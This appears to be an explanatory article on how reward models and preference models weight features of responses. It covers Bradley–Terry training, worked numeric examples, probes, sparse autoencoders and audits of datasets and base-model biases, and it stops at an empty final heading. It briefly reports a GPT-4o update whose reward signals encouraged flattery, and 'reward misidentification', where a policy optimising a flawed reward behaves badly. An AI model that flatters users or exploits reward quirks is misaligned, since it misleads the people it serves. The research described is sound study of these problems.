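# How reward and preference models weight the features of a situation, and whether the weighting can be revised

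## How a reward model turns a response into a score

A reward model (or preference model) is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, a score for how good the response is. Developers of AI systems use reward models in place of human judges. Most people can tell which of two answers to a request for advice is better, but few could write down a rule that picks the better one every time, and no company could pay people to read every response a language model produces during training. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human choices between responses, train a network to predict those choices, and then rely on its scores.

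Two responses to the same prompt usually differ in many ways at once, such as length, accuracy, tone and how sure they sound. A feature is any property of the response, the prompt or the situation the prompt describes, and its weight is how much the score depends on it. A reward model learns some weighting of features as it learns to predict human choices. Developers then train a second model to earn high scores, so if the reward model gives extra points for long answers, the second model will tend to write them. Researchers are still working out how to measure a reward model's weights, whether the weights vary with the situation as good judgment would require, and how to change them.

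### From human choices to a trained assistant

The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they improve the language model by sampling responses from it and rating them with the reward model. The language model in this last step is called the policy.

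*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The data for the reward model covered about 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a separate test, reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose rankings they had trained on, and 69.6% accurate for other contractors. A reward model thus predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have. Its scores reflect a kind of average over people who disagreed on more than a quarter of the pairs.

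In the last step, the policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score. The penalty is a number β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the main reason for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy would soon write responses unlike them.

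RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert places it between instruction tuning, in which a model imitates good examples, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Companies also combine several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like a response, and attributes the resulting behaviour to the set of signals and their "relative weighting". In April 2025 an update to the GPT-4o model added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. By the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's engineers could see how the signals were weighted because they had chosen how to combine them, but the weights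 inside a single reward model are harder to determine.

### The value head

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token the network computes a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that encodes the text so far. The last layer converts the hidden state into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and these numbers determine how likely each token is to come next.

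To make a reward model, developers take a trained language model and replace this last layer with a value head, a layer that has only one output. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, an online research post, describes the replacement for a model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens: where the old layer produced 50,000 numbers, the new one produces a single reward. The network reads the prompt and the whole response, and the value head acts on the hidden state at the final token. If that hidden state is h = (h₁, h₂, …, hₙ) and the value head has coefficients u = (u₁, u₂, …, uₙ), then

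score = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + uₙhₙ.

The design has changed little as models have grown. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) is a 72-billion-parameter language model with a linear layer of this sort on top. Its developers trained it for only one pass over the human preference data because they found that longer training did not improve the results.

The complex computation happens before the value head, in the layers that turn text into h. Training normally adjusts those layers together with the head, so a feature's effect on the score can change either because u has changed or because the network now encodes the feature differently in h.

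### The Bradley–Terry model and the training loss

People supply choices, and the network has to produce scores. The link between the two is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a positive strength p, and that item A beats item B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If we write each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, which may be any number, the formula becomes

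P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

σ is the logistic function, so the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a person will prefer the first response. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead for the first response gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88.

Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is

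loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the rejected response scores higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says the formula is appealing because it yields a simple loss, and cautions that using it does not imply that human values are single numbers or that human choices follow a logistic curve.

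### A worked example

Suppose that a reward model took account of only three features and combined them like this:

score = 2.0 × correct + 0.5 × (words/100) − 1.0 × hedged

Here "correct" and "hedged" are 1 if the response has the property and 0 otherwise. The reward model scores two answers to the same question, one correct but hedged, the other wrong, long and confident.

| | Correct | Words | Hedged | Calculation | Score |
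|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | yes | 100 | yes | 2.0 + 0.5 − 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Answer B | no | 400 | no | 0 + 2.0 − 0 | 2.0 |

The wrong answer, B, scores 0.5 points higher than the correct one, A, even though correctness has the largest coefficient. B gains 1.5 points for its 300 extra words and 1.0 for its confident tone, while A gains 2.0 for being right. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that a person would choose B with probability σ(0.5), or about 0.62.

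Suppose a person chooses A. The model had given that choice a probability of 0.38, so the loss is −ln 0.38, or about 0.97. (Had the person chosen B, the loss would have been 0.47.) A training step then shifts each coefficient in proportion to how much the two answers differ on its feature. With a step size of 0.1, the coefficient for correctness rises from 2.0 to 2.06, the one for length falls from 0.5 to 0.31, and the one for hedging moves from −1.0 to −0.94. Answer A now scores 1.44 and answer B 1.25, so A ranks higher. The person may have cared only about correctness, but the label records only which answer won, so the step changed all three coefficients. The length coefficient changed most because the answers differed most in length, as measured in the formula's units.

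Developers don't write down weights like these, and an ordinary reward model contains no list of them. None of its billions of parameters is labeled "hedged", so researchers have to infer the weights from the outside or search for them within the network. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward that looks more like the toy formula. The researchers built it because ordinary preference training hides what drives the reward. They turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 separately scored criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model grades each response on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the grades, so anyone can look up the coefficient for, say, sycophancy.

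### Why only differences between scores carry meaning

Adding 10 to both scores in the example gives answer A 11.5 and answer B 12.0, but the difference is still 0.5 and the predicted probability is still 0.62. Human choices can't show which version of the scores is right, because both versions predict the same choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI shifted the InstructGPT reward model's scores so that answers written by the contractors averaged zero, which did not change the loss.

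The amount added to the scores may even vary from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and proves that equivalent functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. A score of 3 for a poem and a score of 1 for a tax calculation therefore do not show that the reward model rates the poem more highly. Scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt, such as two poems written for the same request.

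When a reward model compares responses to the same prompt, a feature of the situation can affect the choice only by changing the weight of something that varies between the responses. Suppose a prompt comes from a person with a medical emergency. Every response to that prompt shares this feature, so any points the model adds for emergencies cancel when it compares two responses. The emergency can still affect the choice if, for example, it makes a clear instruction to call an ambulance count for more.

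Multiplying the scores, unlike shifting them, changes the model's predictions. Doubling every score in the example widens answer B's lead to 1.0 and raises its predicted chance of winning to 0.73. The effect on a policy can be much larger. In theory, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(score/β), up to a common factor. With β at 0.1, a half-point lead multiplies the probability of answer B relative to answer A by 148, and doubling the scores raises that factor to about 22,000. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) concludes that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies. The standard test of a reward model, its accuracy in predicting choices, depends only on the ranking, so it cannot detect this difference.

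### Three meanings of "weight"

In the toy formula, the weight of length is clearly 0.5. For a real reward model, researchers use "weight" for at least three quantities, which may not match.

The most literal weight is a coefficient in the value head. Every standard reward model has these coefficients, and anyone with access to the model can print them out. But each one applies to a position in the hidden state, and the positions aren't labeled, so you can't learn anything about how the model weights length from knowing that u₂₀₁₇ is 0.03.

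A weight can also be a statistical association between chosen features of a response and its score, measured across a set of examples. Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as any function that assigns a number to a prompt and response, and they define a reward model's linear reliance as the coefficients of the best linear prediction of its score from a list of such features. They stress that linear reliance depends jointly on the reward model, the list of features and the set of examples. The toy formula shows why. Suppose that correct answers run to 300 words and score 3.5, wrong answers run to 100 words and score 0.5, and none of the answers hedge. A researcher who lists only length will find that the score rises by 1.5 points per 100 words, three times the true coefficient, because the longer answers are also the correct ones. If the researcher adds correctness to the list and includes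 some examples in which long answers are wrong, the estimate falls to the true value of 0.5.

The remaining sense is a counterfactual effect, the change in the score when one feature of a response changes and everything else stays fixed. If one of the 300-word answers is padded to 400 words without altering its content, its score rises from 3.5 to 4.0. This effect determines how much a policy can gain from an easy change like padding, but it is also the hardest to measure cleanly, since real padding tends to add repetition or change the tone. In the toy formula, the counterfactual effect equals the coefficient for every response, but in a neural network it may differ between responses. A hundred extra words might raise the score of an essay and lower the score of a reply to "what time is it in Tokyo?", in which case a single weight for length would average over opposite effects.

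### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The numbers in a reward model's hidden state have no labels, so researchers need a way to connect them to features that people recognise. The hidden state at the final token is a natural place to start because it contains all the information the value head can use. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) therefore treats it as the model's representation of preference.

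A probe is a direction in the hidden state that tracks one feature. To make a probe for hedging, a researcher could collect a few hundred hedged responses and a few hundred direct ones, record the hidden state for each, and find the direction that best separates the two groups. The position of a new response along that direction then indicates how hedged it is. A working probe shows that the network encodes the feature, but not that the score depends on it. If the probe's direction in the final hidden state is at right angles to the value head's coefficients, moving the hidden state along that direction doesn't change the score.

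A probe requires the researcher to choose the feature beforehand. A sparse autoencoder does not: it is a second, smaller network that learns a long list of features from the hidden states themselves and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, set out the procedure in two equations:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b.

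The encoder W_enc turns a hidden state x into a much longer list of feature activations, and TopK sets all but the K largest to zero. The decoder W_dec uses the remaining activations to build an approximation x̂ of x, and training minimizes the difference between the two. Their list had 16 times as many entries as the hidden state, which comes to 65,536 features for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. At most 192 of these are active at a time.

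Zhang and colleagues then attached the value head directly to the feature activations, so the score became the sum of each activation multiplied by its own coefficient. Feature 58353, for example, is active on calculations and programming, and each unit of activation adds 0.000801 to the score. In this design, a value-head coefficient belongs to a feature with a description, although another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the description based on the texts on which the feature was active.

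A sparse autoencoder can also help interpret an ordinary reward model. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* reports on a model with about 7 billion parameters in which one feature was active when a response contained "I don't know". Switching that feature off raised the score of one such response from 4.79 to 6.02 and did not change the score of the competing response, where the feature was inactive. This is also a counterfactual effect, but the experimenter edited the hidden state instead of the text.

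### Policies, judges and agents as value models

A network can have a weighting without having a value head. *Direct Preference Optimization* introduced a method that skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the human choices themselves. It works by running the theory of the KL penalty backwards. If the best policy multiplies each starting probability by e^(score/β), then the score can be recovered from the two probabilities:

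score = β × ln(policy's probability of the response / starting model's probability of the response) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels in any comparison, so the remainder, called the policy's implicit reward, can go straight into the Bradley–Terry loss. With β at 0.1, a response that training has made 148 times as likely has an implicit reward of 0.5. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit rewards with value heads trained from the same six language models, on the same data and with the same loss. The implicit rewards depended more on the particular words of a response. When responses were paraphrased or translated, the implicit rewards ranked them less accurately than the value heads did, but they did as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code.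 How a model computes its score can affect what the score depends on, even when the model is trained on the same human choices.

Language models also reveal a weighting when they act as judges, a common and cheaper replacement for human labelers. The developer gives the model a prompt and two responses and asks which is better. A well-known judging prompt that Lambert reprints includes an instruction to disregard length, but finding out whether a given judge follows it requires measurement. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fitted statistical weights for a range of attributes to judges' verdicts and found that they differed between two models from the same family. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while the older Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

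The same reasoning applies to an assistant that chooses how to act. *PriceBench* (2026) had 28 language models make bookings and estimated from their choices how sensitive each was to price and what it would pay for other attributes. The estimate comes from a ratio of coefficients. If an extra point of quality raises the odds of a booking as much as a 30-dollar discount does, the agent in effect values the point at 30 dollars. *Utility Engineering* (2025) concludes that language models have coherent value systems, which become more coherent as the models get larger. A model can be summarised by a set of weights only if its choices are coherent, but coherent choices do not prove that the network stores those weights. Reward models, judges, and policies or agents whose choices can be analysed in this way are all value models, so we can ask what each of them counts and how heavily.

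## Where the weights come from

A reward model learns its weights from human choices, but many weightings can usually explain the same choices. The weights it learns also depend on which responses people chose between, on the language model the developers started from, and on accidents in how they collected the data.

### One choice fits many weightings

Suppose a reward model takes account of only two features, whether an answer is correct and whether it cites a source:

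score = a × correct + b × cites

In every training pair, the correct answer cites a source and the wrong answer does not, and people choose the correct answer 88% of the time. If the reward model gives a points for correctness and b points for citing a source, the correct answer leads by a + b in every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-point lead corresponds to a 0.88 probability of being chosen, so any a and b that add up to 2 fit the data perfectly.

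| a | b | Chance that a correct answer with a source beats a wrong one without | Chance that a correct answer without a source beats a wrong one with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

All three weightings have the same training loss and would do equally well on a test made up of similar pairs. A million more such pairs would determine the sum of a and b more precisely but leave their difference unknown. A few hundred pairs in which only the wrong answer cites a source would be enough to determine that difference.

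The same gap can hide differences between people. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) considers users who value helpfulness and users who value honesty. If every helpful response in the data is also honest, both kinds of user make the same choices, and a model that must distinguish between them has an expected error rate of 50%.

Real features are rarely correlated this closely, but strong correlations are common. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested their effect with UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated choices from a fixed rule in which following instructions counted three times as much as truthfulness, then trained reward models on the texts and choices but not the ratings. They varied how strongly the two ratings correlated in the training data, and tested each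 model on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs with a negative correlation.

| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy, negative correlation | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

As the correlation rose, accuracy fell by less than two points on familiar pairs and by almost seven on the other pairs. A developer who looked only at the first row would hardly notice a problem. In UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation is 0.63. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) had already named this kind of failure "reward misidentification", in which the learned reward has a low test error but a system that optimises it behaves badly.

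Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that enough data would eventually separate the features if their correlation is imperfect, but it may take a lot. In an ordinary regression with two features that have a correlation of 0.9, you need about five times as many examples to estimate each coefficient as precisely as you would if the features were uncorrelated.

The standard by which people judge can also be correlated with what they are judging. In one part of HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, people judged responses by their helpfulness, and in another by their harmlessness. The prompts in the two parts are very different. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models that received the standard as an input, then swapped the standards between the two kinds of prompt. When each kind of prompt had always come with its own standard in training, all three designs they tried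 fell to just below 55% accuracy after the swap.

### When people overlook what matters

People may also miss the difference that matters most. A factual error in a fluent answer is easy to overlook, and the resulting near-even split of choices looks the same as indifference. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes a choice between A and B with the formula

log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × (value of A − value of B).

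Here the values are those a person would assign after careful thought, and attention is how strongly the difference between them affects the choice. The default covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. If 60% of people choose A, the log-odds are about 0.4. The difference in value could be 0.4 with attention at 1, 4 with attention at 0.1, or zero with a default of 0.4. Xing proves that for any values, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. Collecting more choices of the same kind therefore cannot identify the values, whatever model a developer fits to them.

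Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose A is the best of three responses, B is second and C is the worst. A's merits are hard to see, so people prefer it to B, and to C, only 60% of the time. C is obviously worse than B, so they prefer B to C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons gives B the highest score, because B's large margin over C outweighs its small deficit against A.

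If scores fully explained people's choices, the log-odds for A over B and for B over C would add up to the log-odds for A over C. Xing tested this on 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds did not fit any set of scores, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average. The excess is statistically significant but small, and it could also come from pooling votes across different people and prompts.

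Collecting different kinds of data may help more than collecting larger amounts. In an experiment on judging the angles of bars, Xing found that people's choices revealed almost nothing about how much two options differed, while the time they took to choose revealed some information. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on robot learning, proposes detecting which features the existing data leave uncertain and asking new questions about those.

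### Finding the features in a preference dataset

Developers can inspect a dataset for such gaps before they train on it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a dataset's measurable and expressed preferences. Measurable preferences are the features that vary between the two responses in a pair. If both responses are always polite, no one can learn from the choices how much people care about politeness. Expressed preferences are the features that predict which response people chose.

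Their method starts with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. For each pair of responses, they subtract one embedding from the other and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It learns 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when the first response has more of it and negative when the second does. This stage doesn't use the human choices, so a developer could check what a dataset can measure before paying anyone to label it.

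To describe a feature, the researchers show a language model five pairs of responses with large values for that feature and ask what distinguishes the responses. Another model reads 300 other pairs and judges which response in each pair fits the description better. The researchers keep the description only if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature's values.

Finally, they fit a logistic regression for each feature:

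P(first response preferred) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length).

The coefficient β is the feature's weight in the dataset, meaning its statistical association with which response is preferred. The formula controls for length because people in many datasets tend to favour longer responses. The researchers also convert β into the difference in win rate between pairs where the first response has more of the feature and pairs where the second does.

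Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. On average, the features achieved 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance, even though only about four were active per pair. The figure ranged from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF, so a short list of features describes some datasets well but misses most of what predicts the choices in others.

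| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 |
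| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 |

A change of −31 points means that a refusal beats a non-refusing response of the same length roughly 35% of the time. In the pairs with the largest values for this feature, one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often supplied unsafe content. People labeling HH-RLHF tended to prefer refusals. Developers often train one reward model on several datasets, and a mixture of these two would contain contradictory evidence about refusals. Movva and colleagues also used their features to relabel harmful choices and to personalise predictions.

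The way developers generate responses affects which preferences they can measure. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked a single model for four responses with diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. A reward model trained on PRISM alone would have little chance to learn how people weigh these differences in content.

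### What the correlations leave open

The largest effect in the table probably arose because the people who labeled Community Alignment rejected advice about sustainability that they had not asked for. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was not relevant to the prompts. A dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the labelers described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, including in answers to people who want to know about it.

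β may also reflect features missing from the regression, so it does not establish why people chose as they did. Some evidence suggests that the features are related to people's reasons. Some Community Alignment participants had written explanations of their choices, which the method never used, and 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the features active for the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. But a match with a stated explanation is much weaker evidence than an experiment in which someone changes one feature and asks people to choose again.

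β also doesn't give the weight that a reward model will learn. In the example where correct answers always cite a source, a regression on citations alone would find a large β whichever of the weightings the trained model learned. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature whether or not the feature caused the choices. Their results are therefore most useful as a list of features to test in the finished reward model.

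### Inverse Constitutional AI

A dataset's preferences can also be written as rules. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles and a language model judges responses by them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reverse this process in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. They start from the choices in a dataset and look for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce them.

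Their program shows a language model one pair of responses at a time, along with the human choice, and prompts it for principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to every pair in the dataset, either picking a response or marking the principle as irrelevant. The program discards principles that rarely apply or that produce more picks against the human choice than for it, and the best of the rest become the constitution.

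In one test, Findeis and colleagues reversed all the human choices in a dataset. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices. With a constitution derived from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the reversed choices that were not used to derive it. The method can therefore capture preferences opposed to those of the language model it uses.

The principles also revealed biases, some of which differed between datasets. A rule to choose the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57.1% of the relevant choices in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM. A rule to favour neutrality over information matched 58.0% of the relevant choices in PRISM but only 40.8% in Chatbot Arena.

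Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking the top ten features and the top ten principles from each dataset. Of their own 50 features, 43 significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. None of the principles captured the preference for unsafe responses on LMArena. The principles tended to be broader, and many still helped to predict choices in a regression that included both lists, so each method finds things the other misses.

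Preference data underdetermine written principles too. Findeis and colleagues note that several constitutions, or sets of principles, may explain the same data equally well, and that a principle may match people's choices without having guided them. A language model proposes the candidate principles by guessing why somebody might prefer a response, so what it already associates with good answers affects which explanations are considered. The language model that a reward model is built on has a similar influence.

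### What the base model contributes

In the earlier example, correct answers always cite a source. If both coefficients start at zero, each training step changes them by the same amount, and both end up at 1. If the network instead marks a source with a 2 while still marking correctness with a 1, the coefficient for citations grows twice as fast and is also multiplied by 2. Citations then contribute 1.6 points of the two-point lead and correctness only 0.4. A correct answer without a source would have a 23% chance of beating a wrong answer with one, instead of 50%. The human choices and the training loss are the same in both cases. Real training also changes the encoding, but it starts from the one the base model learned.

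Reward models trained on the same choices turn out differently. The 25 reward models in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) performed about equally well on familiar data but disagreed on unfamiliar data, and they disagreed more when their base models came from separate pretraining runs. Reward models can differ by chance even when they share a base model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses varied substantially among ten value heads trained on the same data and attached to the same frozen language model.

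Some of the differences between reward models depend on which pretrained model they were built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading public reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They gave the models 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and ranked possible answers by score. To analyse the rankings, they used psychologists' lists of words for agency (individual goals, as in "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, as in "love" and "friends"). The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. In earlier work, the group compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference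 data. The highest-scoring answers were variations of "Love" for the Gemma-based model and of "Freedom" for the Llama-based one.

To find where the difference came from, Christian and colleagues measured the probability that the language models themselves gave each word as an answer. The same difference appeared in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama and in the pretrained versions they came from, so it was present before the models were trained to follow instructions or predict preferences.

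They also treated the difference between the two language models as a reward. The formula for a policy's implicit reward works for any two language models, and gives the reward that would turn one into the other. Because the ratio of their probabilities can be huge for words that neither model would ever produce, the researchers weighted its logarithm by the average probability:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p),

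where p is Gemma's probability for a word and q is Llama's. In a comparison of small models from the two families, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that they tried, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, kept all training settings identical, and varied the source and amount of preference data. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models narrowed early in training and then stabilised without closing. A second dataset, Unified Feedback, gave similar results, so the source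 of the data mattered little. The amount mattered more, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference.

Training on more data did not always remove the differences between base models. Reward models based on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, favoured communion more than those based on Gemma, and the gap between Qwen and the other two families remained after 100,000 pairs. A large gap between Llama and Gemma also persisted in two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may preserve its biases as well. These results rest mainly on one-word answers, and the controlled experiments used small models. They establish that the base model affects the weighting, but not how much it would change the score of a full-length answer to an ordinary question.

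The base model also affects which styles a reward model prefers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models rank text written by their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. The training data had a similar effect, but the base model's influence remained after the researchers accounted for the data.

### Memorised artefacts of the dataset

Reward models also pick up traces of how their training data was assembled. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this by training a small reward model 25 times on different subsets of a dataset. Each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from the other five. They define memorisation of a pair as the average probability the model gives to the human choice when trained on that pair, minus the average when it was not. If those averages are 0.9 and 0.3, the memorisation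 is 0.6.

They did this for PRISM and Community Alignment, recorded 84 features of every response along with details about the participants, and looked for features that predicted memorisation. In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors was which of the 21 language models had written each response. The reward models had learned to recognise the style of the language models that people usually liked. They predicted choices well when people chose those models' responses, and tended to memorise the choices where people preferred another model's response.

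Community Alignment has only one response-writing model, and the artefact there came from how participants were recruited. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these people and the rest in their English or the topics they discussed, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. The reward models never saw this information directly and could have picked it up only through the participants' prompts and choices.

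Length and compliance followed a similar pattern. On unseen pairs, the reward models favoured longer and more complex responses and those that did what the user asked. When the preferred response was a refusal or a brief answer, sometimes a single word, the models often got the pair right only after training on it. Memorising such exceptions lowers the training loss but leaves the models still favouring long, complex and compliant responses in new cases.

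Verhoeven and colleagues found more memorisation of pairs in which people strongly preferred one response, although one might expect a model to handle these easy cases by general rules and memorise the hard ones. The Bradley–Terry loss may contribute to this, because it keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, even when the ranking is already right. Extending a lead from two points to four cuts the loss from 0.13 to 0.02. In PRISM, the training objective also included the strength of each preference, which could have produced part of the effect. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the reward models received no information about preference strength.

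These findings are associations, and the individual measurements are noisy because each estimate of performance on an unseen pair comes from only five runs. A smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The findings also cast doubt on the usual practice of testing a reward model on pairs held back from its training dataset. Those pairs come from the same language models and waves of participants as the training pairs, so a reward model can do well on them by relying on artefacts. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out entire groups of users, or every response from particular language models.

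## Measuring the weights from a model's scores

Anyone who can run a reward model can use its scores to estimate how heavily it weights many features of a text. A researcher can relate the scores of existing responses to their features, rewrite responses so that one feature changes and compare the scores, or score every possible reply of a simple kind. These methods can give very different results for the same model, and one may show that a feature raises the score while another shows that it lowers it.

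### Regression on a list of features

Suppose that a reward model follows the formula

score = 2 × correct + 0.5 × long,

where "long" is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. A researcher who doesn't know the formula has the scores of 200 answers.

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 answers, each scoring 2.5 | 20 answers, each scoring 2.0 |
| Wrong | 20 answers, each scoring 0.5 | 80 answers, each scoring 0 |

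Long answers score 2.1 on average and short ones 0.4, a difference of 1.7 points. Length accounts for 0.5 points of this. The other 1.2 points come from correctness, which is worth 2 points, because 80% of the long answers are correct and only 20% of the short ones are.

A regression can separate the two features if the researcher has recorded both. Lamparth and colleagues calculate linear reliance as

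g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φ × score].

Φ is a column of feature values for one response, here (correct, long). E is the average over the audit distribution, the fixed set of examples on which the researcher tests the model. In the toy example, E[Φ × score] is (1.2, 1.05), which shows how strongly each feature is associated with the score. The matrix E[ΦΦᵀ] contains the share of answers that have each feature (0.5) and the share that have both (0.4). Multiplying E[Φ × score] by the inverse of this matrix removes the overlap between the features and gives the true coefficients, g = (2, 0.5). If the regression included only length and a constant, it would give 1.7 for length.

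Linear reliance can also be affected by the arbitrary amount that a reward model can add to all scores for a prompt. Researchers can avoid this by giving each prompt its own constant in the regression, so that the coefficients depend only on differences between responses to the same prompt.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used a regression of this kind to study what a reward model learns from HH-RLHF. They compared two models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Its developers had trained one on three other datasets and the second on HH-RLHF as well. GPT-4 Turbo labeled every dialogue for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the intended targets of training, and the other 17 were features that a model might pick up by accident, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. The regression was

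score = constant for the pair + sum of (β × feature) + error,

and Revel and colleagues call β the "feature imprint". The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the first model and 2.09 in the second, whose scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence was 1.40 in the first and 0.81 in the second. Training on HH-RLHF thus appears to have had the intended effect on the weights, although eloquence still counted.

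The second model's ranking still differed from the human choice in 26% of the pairs. Some of those human choices may be mistakes or close calls. GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the human choice in 86% of the pairs where both reward models matched it, but in only 34% of the pairs where neither did.

The imprints reflect GPT-4 Turbo's interpretation of harmlessness. Omitting a relevant feature from the list could also distort them, as omitting correctness did in the toy example.

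### Changing one feature at a time

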